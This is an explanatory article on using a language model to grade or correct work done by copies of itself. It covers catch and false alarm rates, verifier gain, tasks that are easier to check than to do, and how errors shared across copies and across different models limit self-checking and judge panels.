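# Using a language model to grade or correct work done by copies of itself

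## What it means for a model to check its own copies

Self-checking is the use of a language model to grade or correct text that the same model produced. It is common in systems that split a large job into parts. One instance of the model assigns the parts, other instances do them, and another instance checks the results before anyone uses them. This is cheap and needs neither a human reader nor a second model. However, the gap in the model that caused a mistake may also cause the checking instance to miss it. Experiments are needed to find out how often that happens, and understanding them takes some vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

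### Weights, context and copies

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets their values, which normally stay fixed while people use the model. To produce text, a program takes some existing text and uses the weights to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It then samples one token, meaning it picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The input text is called the context, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines as the set of tokens included when sampling from a model. It contains the instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or tool results.

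A copy is another running instance of the same model, with the same weights but possibly a different context. Two copies with identical contexts can still give different answers, because sampling involves chance. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that the company's agents behave differently from run to run, even with the same prompt. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses such differences to estimate each model's chance of solving a problem, by drawing 64 answers from the model and taking the share that are correct.

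Some mistakes come from random sampling, and a second copy would probably not repeat them. Others come from the weights, such as a false belief about a date, and a second copy may well make the same mistake or accept it when it sees it. A mistake of this second kind is a shared error. The instance that produced an output is the worker, and the instance that grades or corrects it is the checker. The checker may work inside the worker's conversation (in-context self-review) or in a new one that does not contain the worker's conversation (fresh-context review).

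### Orchestrators and subagents

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. In the systems most relevant here, one agent, the orchestrator, splits a task into pieces and assigns each piece to a subagent. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of this kind of delegation, describes a subagent as having its own isolated context window, a specialised prompt and a short list of permitted tools. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), which reports on a system for writing machine-checkable proofs, explains that the subagent cannot see the orchestrator's conversation and works only from the instructions, notes and files that the orchestrator supplies. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a subagent returns only a summary of its work, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, so an orchestrator that checks its subagents may be checking only a summary.

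Designers choose what the orchestrator does with the returned work. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), the orchestrator determines, among other things, how to combine the outputs (by majority vote, for example) and whether it can override a subagent's decision.

A subagent is a copy of its orchestrator only if both have the same weights, which isn't always the case. The research system that Anthropic described in 2025 used Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 for the subagents. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* notes that a custom subagent can have its own model.

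### What a checker may have to do

"Check this" can mean several different jobs, and a result about one does not automatically hold for another.

The simplest check is to accept or reject an answer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) gave the checker a question and an answer and asked it to act as a teacher evaluating a student, reason step by step, and end with "correct" or "incorrect".

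A checker can instead give each output a score. In Anthropic's research system, a judge model gave each output a score between 0 and 1, along with a pass or fail. Any score can be turned into a decision to accept or reject by setting a threshold, and a higher threshold makes the checker stricter. *SelfCheck* (2023) describes an early method in which a model, now outdated, checked its own reasoning step by step and produced a confidence score. Raising the threshold increased the share of right answers among those accepted from 59.4% to 82.2% on one set of mathematics questions, and from 34.6% to 50.8% on a harder set.

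A checker can also compare two outputs and pick the better one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes this kind of ranking from verification, which judges each candidate on its own against a standard of correctness. The distinction matters because the better of two outputs may still be wrong.

Writing a critique means saying what is wrong with an output, and ideally where. A critique can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, so its quality has to be measured separately from the verdict. Revising goes further and replaces the output. Unlike a checker that only accepts or rejects, a reviser can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so an experiment on revision has to count both the answers it repaired and the answers it broke.

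### Catch rate and false alarm rate

A checker that accepts or rejects outputs has a catch rate, the share of wrong outputs it rejects, and a false alarm rate, the share of right outputs it rejects. The work it checks has a base rate, the share of outputs that were right before any check.

The literature uses several names for the same quantities. Lu et al. and Zhou et al. call an accepted output a "positive", so a false positive is a wrong output that the checker accepted. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) uses the medical terms sensitivity and specificity, and *Give Up to Get More* (2026) uses false acceptance and false rejection.

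| Quantity | Names in the papers |
|---|---|
| Catch rate | True negative rate (Zhou and colleagues); specificity (Lee and colleagues) |
| 1 − catch rate | False positive rate (Lu and colleagues); false acceptance rate (*Give Up to Get More*) |
| False alarm rate | False negative rate (Lu and colleagues); false rejection rate (*Give Up to Get More*) |
| 1 − false alarm rate | True positive rate (Lu and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues); sensitivity (Lee and colleagues) |

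The table does not hold for papers that count faults as positives. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the positives are safety violations, so the true positive rate is the catch rate. The paper's preferred summary is Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which equals the catch rate minus the false alarm rate whichever class counts as positive.

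Two cases from 2023 show what poor values look like. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* had a model check plans for stacking blocks and used a conventional program to determine which plans were valid. The model accepted 54 of 55 valid final plans and 38 of 45 invalid ones, giving a false alarm rate of 1.8% and a catch rate of 15.6%. *SelfCheck* cites a worse case, an earlier finding that GPT-3.5, asked to verify whole chains of reasoning, accepted 98% of both right and wrong solutions on one benchmark and 100% of both on another. These models are long obsolete, but the pattern of few false alarms and few catches is worth recognising, because a checker that accepts nearly everything looks good on any test where most of the work is right.

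### Verifier gain

Suppose subagents return 100 outputs, of which 80 are right. The checker has a catch rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 10%, so it rejects 8 of the 20 wrong outputs and 8 of the 80 right ones. It accepts the other 84, of which 72 (85.7%) are right.

The improvement from 80% to 85.7% is the verifier gain, a measure that Lu and colleagues introduced: the share right among accepted outputs, minus the share right before checking. With *b* for the base rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false alarm rate,

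$$\text{gain} = \frac{b(1-f)}{b(1-f)+(1-b)(1-c)} - b$$

and a little algebra turns this into

$$\text{gain} = \frac{b(1-b)(c-f)}{b(1-f)+(1-b)(1-c)}.$$

The second form is more useful. The gain is positive exactly when the catch rate exceeds the false alarm rate, and it shrinks towards zero when nearly all the work is right or nearly all of it is wrong. It can never exceed the original error rate, 1 − *b*. The table below gives variations on the example.

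| Right before the check, of 100 | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Accepted | Right among accepted | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0% | 10% | 92 | 72 (78.3%) | −1.7 |
| 80 | 10% | 10% | 90 | 72 (80.0%) | 0 |
| 80 | 40% | 10% | 84 | 72 (85.7%) | +5.7 |
| 80 | 70% | 10% | 78 | 72 (92.3%) | +12.3 |
| 90 | 40% | 10% | 87 | 81 (93.1%) | +3.1 |
| 50 | 40% | 10% | 75 | 45 (60.0%) | +10.0 |
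| 20 | 40% | 10% | 66 | 18 (27.3%) | +7.3 |

The same checker raises accuracy by ten percentage points when the worker is right half the time, but by only three when the worker is right 90% of the time. An engineer can therefore learn little about the gain on routine work from a gain measured on a hard benchmark, even if both of the checker's error rates stay the same, which they may not.

Checker accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is a poor substitute for verifier gain. In the example, the checker gives 80 correct verdicts out of 100: it accepts 72 right outputs and rejects 8 wrong ones. A checker that accepted everything without reading it would also score 80. Collot and colleagues report a real case in which 83 of 1,000 responses contained violations. Accuracy was higher for a judge that missed 36 of the violations than for one that missed 20. Verifier gain, calculated from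 their counts, was 4.2 points for the first judge and 5.8 for the second.

The gain also counts only accepted outputs. In the example, the checker rejects 16 outputs, 8 right and 8 wrong. If the system drops those tasks, only 72 of 100 end with a right answer, fewer than with no check. If it sends each one back to a fresh worker until the checker accepts something, the result depends on how many attempts it allows. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that the chance of success on a single task is the chance that the checker accepts anything, times the share right among accepted outputs. If every task is equally hard, that comes to 72% with one attempt, 83.5% with two and 85.4% with three. More attempts cannot raise it above 85.7%, the share right among accepted outputs.

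Tasks are rarely equally hard, though. In the extreme case, the worker always solves 80 of the tasks and never solves the other 20. After the first round of checking, 85.7% of accepted outputs are right, as before. But resampling the 20 tasks the worker can't solve only gives the checker more chances to accept a wrong answer, and if its verdicts vary independently between attempts, it eventually accepts one for each. The final score is 80%, the same as without checking. Real workers fall between these two cases. Iyengar notes that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, solved an average problem in a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time. If the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one right answer for 96% of them. The measured solve rates imply 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

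The way a paper averages therefore matters. Zhou and colleagues compute a "verification gain" for each problem and then take the mean. In the extreme case, this gives zero, while the pooled formula gives 5.7 points. Lu and colleagues use the pooled formula, but they tested their measure against actual resampling on 144 pairings of worker and checker, with up to ten attempts per problem. They found that it tracked the real improvement, more closely at ten attempts than at three.

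### What "reliably" could mean

Whether a model can check its copies *reliably* has no single answer, because people use the word for at least three different standards.

The weakest claim is that checking is better than not checking. This requires that the checker flag a larger share of wrong outputs than of correct ones, and that there be a sensible way to handle the rejected outputs. The checker in the example meets this standard, even though it misses most of the errors.

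A much stricter standard is that the checker can replace an outside check, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a human reviewer. This depends on how many of the accepted outputs are wrong. In the example, 12 of 84 are wrong, or one in seven, and few people would drop their tests at that error rate. To reduce it to one in a hundred with the same worker and the same false alarm rate, the catch rate would have to rise from 40% to about 96%. Stroebl and colleagues explain that extra attempts cannot make up the difference because they don't lower the chance that an accepted answer is wrong. Only a checker that never accepts a wrong answer, such as a proof checker, removes this limit.

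The remaining standard is that the error rates are known well enough to plan around. A mediocre checker can meet it. Lee and colleagues use a correction from 1978 that recovers the true share of right outputs from the share the checker accepted:

$$b = \frac{\text{share accepted} - (1-c)}{c-f}$$

In the example this is (0.84 − 0.60) / 0.30, which gives back the original 80%. Because the formula divides by *c* − *f*, a weak checker magnifies errors. When the difference is 0.30, an error of one percentage point in the share accepted becomes an error of more than three points in the estimate, and when the two rates are equal the formula is undefined. Iyengar offers some evidence that this kind of planning works. A method that estimated the errors of imperfect checkers from a small labelled sample, and divided a computing budget accordingly, came within 0.8 percentage points of the best division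 in hindsight. The labels have to come from a source other than the checker, and they go out of date when the worker changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying error rates measured on one model's outputs to another's without a specific justification.

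## Deciding whether the work is easier to check than to do

Catch rates and false alarm rates depend heavily on the task, and an engineer can often guess before building a checker whether a copy of the worker has a reasonable chance of checking its work well. The usual argument for self-checking is that recognising a right answer is easier than producing one. There are strong mathematical reasons to believe this for some tasks, but it is false for others.

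### Why a check can be shorter than the work

Solving a Sudoku takes much longer than checking a filled grid. To check it, a person confirms that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 and that the printed digits are still in place. *RLVE* (2025), which describes automatically checked puzzles for training language models, uses this difference. Its program makes a Sudoku by blanking out cells in a complete grid and checks answers against the rules, so nobody has to write a solver.

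Satisfiability problems are also easier to check than to solve. The task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause of a formula holds, where a clause might be "a, or not b, or c". With 30 variables there are over a billion combinations, but checking one of them against 100 three-variable clauses takes at most 300 look-ups. But if a subagent reports that no combination works, there is generally no short way to confirm it.

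*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) extends the argument to reasoning in general by treating a piece of reasoning as a path through a network of statements. The worker has to find a path from premises to conclusion, while the checker only has to confirm each step. This works if the worker wrote down every step and each step can be checked separately. Even then, long arguments are more likely to be wrongly rejected. A checker that wrongly objects to one sound step in 100 will reject 63% of flawless 100-step arguments if its mistakes are independent.

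*Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of solutions to difficult mathematics problems, tested three models on their own long solutions. It compared the share of steps that human annotators considered correct with the share on which the model's verdict matched the annotators'. The second share was higher on all but a few problems, which the paper treats as evidence that verifying tends to be easier than solving. That seems too generous, because a checker that accepted every step would get the same score on both measures. The result shows only that the models did better than such a checker.

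Errors within a single task also differ in how hard they are to detect. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) measures this in logic puzzles whose clues place people and their attributes in a row of houses. The verification cost of a false claim is the smallest number of clues that together rule it out. If one clue puts the doctor in house 1, then "the doctor lives in house 3" has a verification cost of one. A checker could easily catch that error and miss another in the same puzzle with a verification cost of five.

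Checking a design choice may be as much work as making it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a plan to solve climate change. Judging the plan raises complex economic questions, which may depend on predictions about the effects of climate change. Similarly, when a subagent recommends a database, the checker has to think of the alternatives and estimate how each would handle the load, which is most of the original job.

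### Two opposite measures with one name

The generation–verification gap is the difference between how well a model produces right answers and how well it recognises them. Its two common definitions measure this difference in opposite directions.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the generation-verification gap as accuracy after the checker has filtered or reweighted the worker's answers, minus accuracy before. If the checker simply accepts or rejects each answer, this equals the verifier gain, calculated for each question and then averaged. A large gap is good because it means the model is better at recognising right answers than at producing them.

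*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap as Pass@K minus the share of questions for which the verifier picks a right answer. Pass@K is the share of questions for which at least one of K sampled answers is right. A large gap is bad under this definition, because the verifier failed to select right answers that were available.

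Suppose a worker gives four answers to each of ten questions. All four are right on two questions, two are right on six questions, and none are right on the other two. Half of the 40 answers are right, and Pass@4 is 80%. A checker then picks one answer per question.

| What the checker does | Questions right | Gain over the worker's average (first definition) | Shortfall from the best choice (second definition) |
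|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 5 of 10, on average | 0 points | 30 points |
| Picks correctly on four of the six mixed questions | 6 of 10 | 10 points | 20 points |
| Picks a right answer wherever there is one | 8 of 10 | 30 points | 0 points |

When the checker picks one answer per question, the two gaps always add up to the difference between Pass@K and average accuracy, which is 30 points here. A useless checker therefore has a gap of zero under the first definition and 30 points under the second.

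Song and colleagues look for a large gap because they are interested in models that train on the outputs they accept. Saad-Falcon and colleagues want to close their gap by combining many imperfect verifiers. In one comparison they used 33 reward models (models trained to score answers) and language-model judges on answers from Llama 3.3 70B. Because this panel was varied, their success is only weak evidence about how well a worker's own copies would check its answers.

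Song and colleagues tested models on their own answers, but they used base models from 2024 and earlier, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The smallest models had a gap of zero or less under nearly every checking method, even though they solved a fair number of problems. Most models also gained nothing on information retrieval, or on reasoning tasks beyond their ability.

### Recognising answers that a model cannot produce

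It might seem that a model unable to find a right answer could not recognise one either. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, proved that this does not follow. They studied a way of scoring answers that uses the model's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the trained model gives answer *y* to question *x*, π_ref is the same probability before training, and β is a positive constant. According to the theorem, every right answer can outscore every wrong one by a margin δ even if training has multiplied the chance of producing a right answer by no more than *e*^(δ/β).

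This is because the score depends on the ratio of an answer's probability after training to its probability before. Suppose the model starts with a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing a right answer, and training triples the probability of every right answer while leaving the wrong ones almost unchanged. Right answers now score about β ln 3 higher than wrong ones, so the score separates them perfectly, even though the model's chance of producing a right answer is still only three in a trillion.

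Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes that visit every point of a network exactly once. They trained Pythia-1B, a small open model from 2023, on pairs of routes, one a valid cycle and the other not. On new networks, it scored the valid route higher 99.3% of the time. When they asked it to generate routes, it produced no valid cycles, even for networks it had seen in training.

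This shows what is possible, but it is weak evidence about ordinary self-checking. The researchers trained the model for this one judgement with labelled examples and read the score from its probabilities, whereas an orchestrator usually just asks a copy whether an answer is right.

### Recalled facts

When a model states a fact from memory, a copy checking it has no steps to inspect and, without documents, can only draw on the same weights. Recognizing the correct answer may still be easier than recalling it, as it often is for people.

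Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, investigated how this difference arises. They taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, by training on paraphrased statements. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them, but with more training, production usually caught up. Training the models on unrelated facts then reopened the gap, because production collapsed while recognition declined more slowly.

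The factual gap therefore appears only when a model has seen a fact a moderate number of times. With too little exposure it can neither produce nor recognise the fact, and with enough it can do both. Song and colleagues found no gap on a set of general-knowledge questions, and Davidson and colleagues suggest that the model may have known those facts well. This is plausible, but it is a guess, because nobody outside the developer can inspect the training data.

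Commercial models showed the same pattern when the researchers asked them about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4, an OpenAI flagship at the time, gave the right score 50% of the time. When checking scores, it rejected 88% of false ones (the catch rate) and 20% of true ones (the false alarm rate). If those rates held for its own answers, 87% of the answers it accepted would be right, compared with 50% of all its answers.

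That calculation is probably too optimistic, because the experimenters supplied the false scores, whereas a model's own wrong answers may be errors that its copies share. Another of their tests also suggests this. They asked models whether a given song had held a given place in the American singles chart in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting the song that held that place a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

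Facts that change are particularly hazardous. After being trained on a new answer to an old question, the open models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. A copy may therefore approve an outdated statement that it would not have written itself. Raising the reasoning setting on the commercial models barely changed their overall accuracy at recognising facts.

### Early tests on puzzles and plans, and what has changed

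Many researchers distrust self-checking because of early experiments that are now dated. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to answer questions, judge whether an answer had flaws, and write critiques. They then had the model pick the better of two answers, using either its judgement or its critiques, and compared the pick with the average answer. Both methods beat the average, except on tasks the model could not do at all. On summaries and satisfiability problems, choosing by judgement alone worked better than choosing by critiques, which suggests that a model can sometimes detect a bad answer without being able to say what is wrong with it.

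Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, questioned the mathematical argument that checking should be easier for a model because it takes fewer steps than solving. The difference matters only if the model actually carries out the steps. They suspected that language models do something closer to retrieving similar text, which would make the number of steps largely irrelevant.

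GPT-4 proposed a solution, critiqued it and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. The tasks were making 24 from four numbers, colouring a network so that linked points have different colours, planning how to stack blocks (Blocksworld), and the same block-stacking task with its rules disguised by unrelated words (Mystery Blocksworld). For comparison, a conventional program that always gave the correct verdict replaced GPT-4 as the critic.

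| Task | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Solved with one answer | Solved with self-critique | Solved with a program as checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 89.6% | 20.7% | 5% | 3% | 36–38% |
| Graph colouring | 93.5% | 95.8% | 16% | 2% | 34–38% |
| Blocksworld | 81.4% | 15.5% | 40% | 55% | 60–87% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 99.5% | 97.1% | 4% | 0% | 6–10% |

Graph colouring is a standard example of a problem that is easy to check, since a checker only has to compare the colours at the two ends of each link. Yet GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, and its critiques often cited links that did not exist. The two Blocksworld rows cover the same underlying task, but changing the words raised the false alarm rate from 15.5% to 97.1%. The amount of computation was therefore not what made checking hard for GPT-4.

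Later work got much better results on plans. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, used models from October 2024, which are now old. In the critique prompt, they listed the conditions and effects of every action and told the model to go through the plan one action at a time, checking the conditions and working out the resulting state. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 49.8% to 89.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68% to 89.5%. The smaller Gemma-2 27B did not improve.

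Both the models and the prompts differ from those in the GPT-4 tests, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The prompt does address the objection that models do not carry out the steps, because it makes them write the steps down. But it depends on a task with explicit rules, as Bohnet and colleagues acknowledge when they contrast planning with other kinds of reasoning. Even within planning, scores on a harder set of delivery problems rose only from 18.9% to 32.8%.

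### Questions to ask before building a checker

1. Can a program decide whether the output is right? If so, it should do that part of the check. In the graph-colouring test, asking GPT-4 the same question up to 15 times and letting a program pick out a valid answer raised accuracy from 16% to 40%, without any critique.
2. How much material does it take to expose a typical error? A copy has a better chance when one line is enough than when it must combine passages from several files. Requiring the worker to record intermediate results can shorten the check.
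3. Does the checker have the facts it needs in its context? If it would have to recall them, the obscure and the recently changed ones are the most doubtful, and a source document is worth more than a second opinion.
4. Would the checker have to do the task again? This is common for design choices and for reports that something is absent, such as "there are no other bugs". The check then needs about as large a budget as the original work.
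5. Does the worker ever succeed? An engineer can draw several answers to a few sample tasks and mark them by hand. If none is right, even a perfect checker can only reject them all.

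## Which errors copies share, and what a different model adds

Even when a task is easy to check, a copy may miss an error because it would have made the same one. How often this happens depends on what share of the model's errors are systematic, meaning they occur on items that it gets wrong nearly every time. A second sample usually repeats a systematic error, but it rarely repeats a chance slip on an item that the model usually gets right.

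### Two attempts at every item

Suppose a model answers 1,000 items. It is wrong 90% of the time on 100 of them and 5% of the time on the other 900, so it makes 135 errors (13.5%). The orchestrator gives every item to a second copy and flags those where the two answers differ. Assume for now that two wrong answers to the same item always match, so the orchestrator flags an error by the first copy only when the second copy is right.

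| Items | Errors in the first attempt | Errors that the second attempt exposes | Share exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hard items | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| 900 other items | 45 | about 43 | 95% |
| All 1,000 | 135 | about 52 | 38% |

If the copies erred independently, the second copy would expose 86.5% of the first copy's errors, because it is right on 86.5% of items overall. It actually exposes less than half that share, because the hard items produce two-thirds of the errors and the second copy repeats nine in ten of those.

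Agreement between the copies is also weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it seems. They agree on about 897 items, and 9.3% of those answers are wrong, compared with the 2.4% expected if the copies made errors independently.

An engineer can't tell from the overall error rate whether a model's errors are random slips or recur on the same items, since a model with a 13.5% chance of error on every item would have the same rate as one that always failed on the same 13.5% of items. To find out, the engineer can rerun the items the model got wrong. If most of the new answers are right, the errors were slips and a second attempt is a useful check.

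### Whether two wrong answers match

The assumption that wrong answers match always holds when copies accept or reject a bad output, because the only wrong verdict is to accept it. An open question has many wrong answers, so two copies can both be wrong but disagree, which still reveals an error.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how often wrong answers match. Two open Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, answered every problem in five benchmarks eight times with reasoning mode on and eight times with it off. Each model used the same weights in both modes. The table gives the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match, as a range across the two models.

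| Benchmark | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics, open answers) | 0.10–0.14 | 0.19–0.26 |
| AMC (competition mathematics, open answers) | 0.16–0.22 | 0.25–0.59 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics, open answers) | 0.30–0.38 | 0.49–0.51 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge, ten options) | 0.59–0.60 | 0.75–0.77 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science, four options) | 0.61–0.65 | 0.74–0.77 |

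If wrong answers in the example matched half the time, the second attempt would expose 69% of the errors instead of 38%. If they matched 77% of the time, it would expose about 53%. Comparing attempts therefore works better for open numerical answers, where wrong answers are less likely to match, than for multiple-choice answers or verdicts.

Reasoning raised the match rate in all ten comparisons. Models make fewer errors when they reason, so the two conditions covered different sets of problems. But the rate also rose in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could restrict to problems that both conditions got wrong. On average, fewer than half the answers were right on 37% of problems without reasoning and on 14% with it. A copy checking a reasoning worker has fewer errors to find, but is more likely to repeat the ones that remain.

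Changing the prompt does not necessarily prevent shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed data from a graduate course in which participants wrote their own prompts and drew 50 answers to each assigned question. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the cases from GPQA-Diamond. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement cases. On 28% of the questions, every participant who tried the question got a consistent wrong answer. The participants may have shared code, so their prompts were perhaps less varied than they appear. Part of the agreement came from the order of the answer options, which an engineer can shuffle.

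### How many votes a panel is worth

The example can be extended from two copies to any number. Suppose *k* judges vote on each item and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The effective number of votes is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

The formula comes from survey statistics. The average of *k* independent votes has variance σ²/*k*, where σ² is the variance of one vote. Correlation between votes multiplies this by 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ, and *k*_eff is the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance. It falls from *k* when ρ = 0 to 1 when ρ = 1. For any ρ above zero, *k*_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many judges are added.

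For copies that receive the same prompt and answer separately, ρ depends only on how unevenly the errors fall across items. If *p*ᵢ is the error rate on item *i* and *p* is the overall error rate,

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{p(1-p)}.$$

In the example this is 0.0650 / 0.1168, or about 0.56. Nine copies would be worth 1.65 votes, and no number of copies would be worth more than 1.8.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The reference answer was the one most of 100 human annotators chose. On 1,000 pairs, the mean correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)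 = 2.18 independent votes.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of the 51, all nine gave the same wrong answer, so disagreement among the judges could not have revealed the errors. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

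Kohli also tried rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature (the setting that controls how random the model's output is). None of these changed the effective number of votes by more than 0.03. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94.

Some of this correlation may come from the reference answers. The sample deliberately included many items that annotators disagreed on, and a judge that disagrees with a narrow human majority isn't clearly wrong. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

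### What the panel implies for copies

The nine judges were different models, so 2.18 is not a measurement of nine copies. It does set a limit, though. If the votes on an item are separate draws, the correlation between the errors of models A and B satisfies

$$\rho_{AB} \le \sqrt{\rho_{AA}\,\rho_{BB}},$$

where ρ_AA is the correlation between two copies of A given the same prompt, and ρ_BB the same for B. This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applied to the two models' error rates on each item. It means that two different models can't be more correlated with each other than both are with their own copies.

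The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.603, so the errors of copies of at least one of these models must have a correlation of 0.603 or more on these items, apart from sampling noise. Averaged over the nine models, the correlation between copies must be at least 0.391. Nine copies of a typical member should therefore provide no more independent information than the mixed panel, and probably less.

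The argument does not establish the figure for copies, which could be close to 1 when sampling involves little randomness. It does not cover copies that see different prompts or documents, or copies that discuss their answers before voting, which makes them much less independent. It also concerns judges that answered the question themselves, whereas a checker that reads a worked solution can find a faulty step that it would not have found by solving the problem from scratch.

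*SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns labels for e-commerce data, comes closer to testing a panel of copies, because its judges included several prompts within each model family. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. All 21 judge configurations together were worth about 2.6 independent votes. A panel of any size could be worth at most 1.9 votes if every pair of judges had the within-family correlation, and at most 2.9 if every pair had the cross-family correlation. Adding a family helped more than adding a prompt, and in this study the panel did beat every individual judge.

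### Errors that different models also share

Using a different model to check the work avoids only the errors specific to the worker's weights, not those that models have in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured these shared errors in the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, most of them now old. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choice among the wrong options would give 13% and 33%.

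Pairs of models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. So did pairs of accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. A team that replaces one leading model with another company's may therefore gain less independence than it expects. Some pairs gave almost identical wrong answers. For example, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published link between them.

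Agreement on errors is hard to compare across models, because accurate models agree often simply by being right. Two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors would both be right on 81% of items. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

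One measure of similarity between two models compares their observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities they give to each answer option, with the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy. A value of 0 means that the two models agree no more than independent models would, and higher values mean that they make more similar mistakes. Among 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy.

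Goel and colleagues also tested whether similarity affects judging. Nine models judged free-text answers from 39 models to difficult questions, without seeing the reference answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the same questions (51% against 41%). After they controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the judges. They acknowledge that this does not establish that similarity caused the higher scores, because that would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

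These models are from 2024 or earlier, but a study of current ones found the same kind of overlap between judges of very different design. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Both kinds judged essays, chat replies and other texts against written criteria, and the researchers compared their verdicts with human raters'. The language models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all from their vendors' cheaper ranges.

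The researchers took the 84 most confident errors of a decision model called Jev, 12 from each of seven datasets, and checked how the three language models had judged the same items. Of the 252 verdicts, 96.0% gave the same wrong answer as Jev. If the errors were independent, the expected share would be 50.3%, based on how often each language model gave that answer on other items with the same criterion and the same human label. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the share was 86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three vendors also made most of these errors.

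This overlap limits the value of combining the judges. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated systems in which a decision model answers first and passes its less confident verdicts to a language model. With the cheaper language models, the best of these systems beat the best single judge by only 2.7 points, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the confidence threshold.

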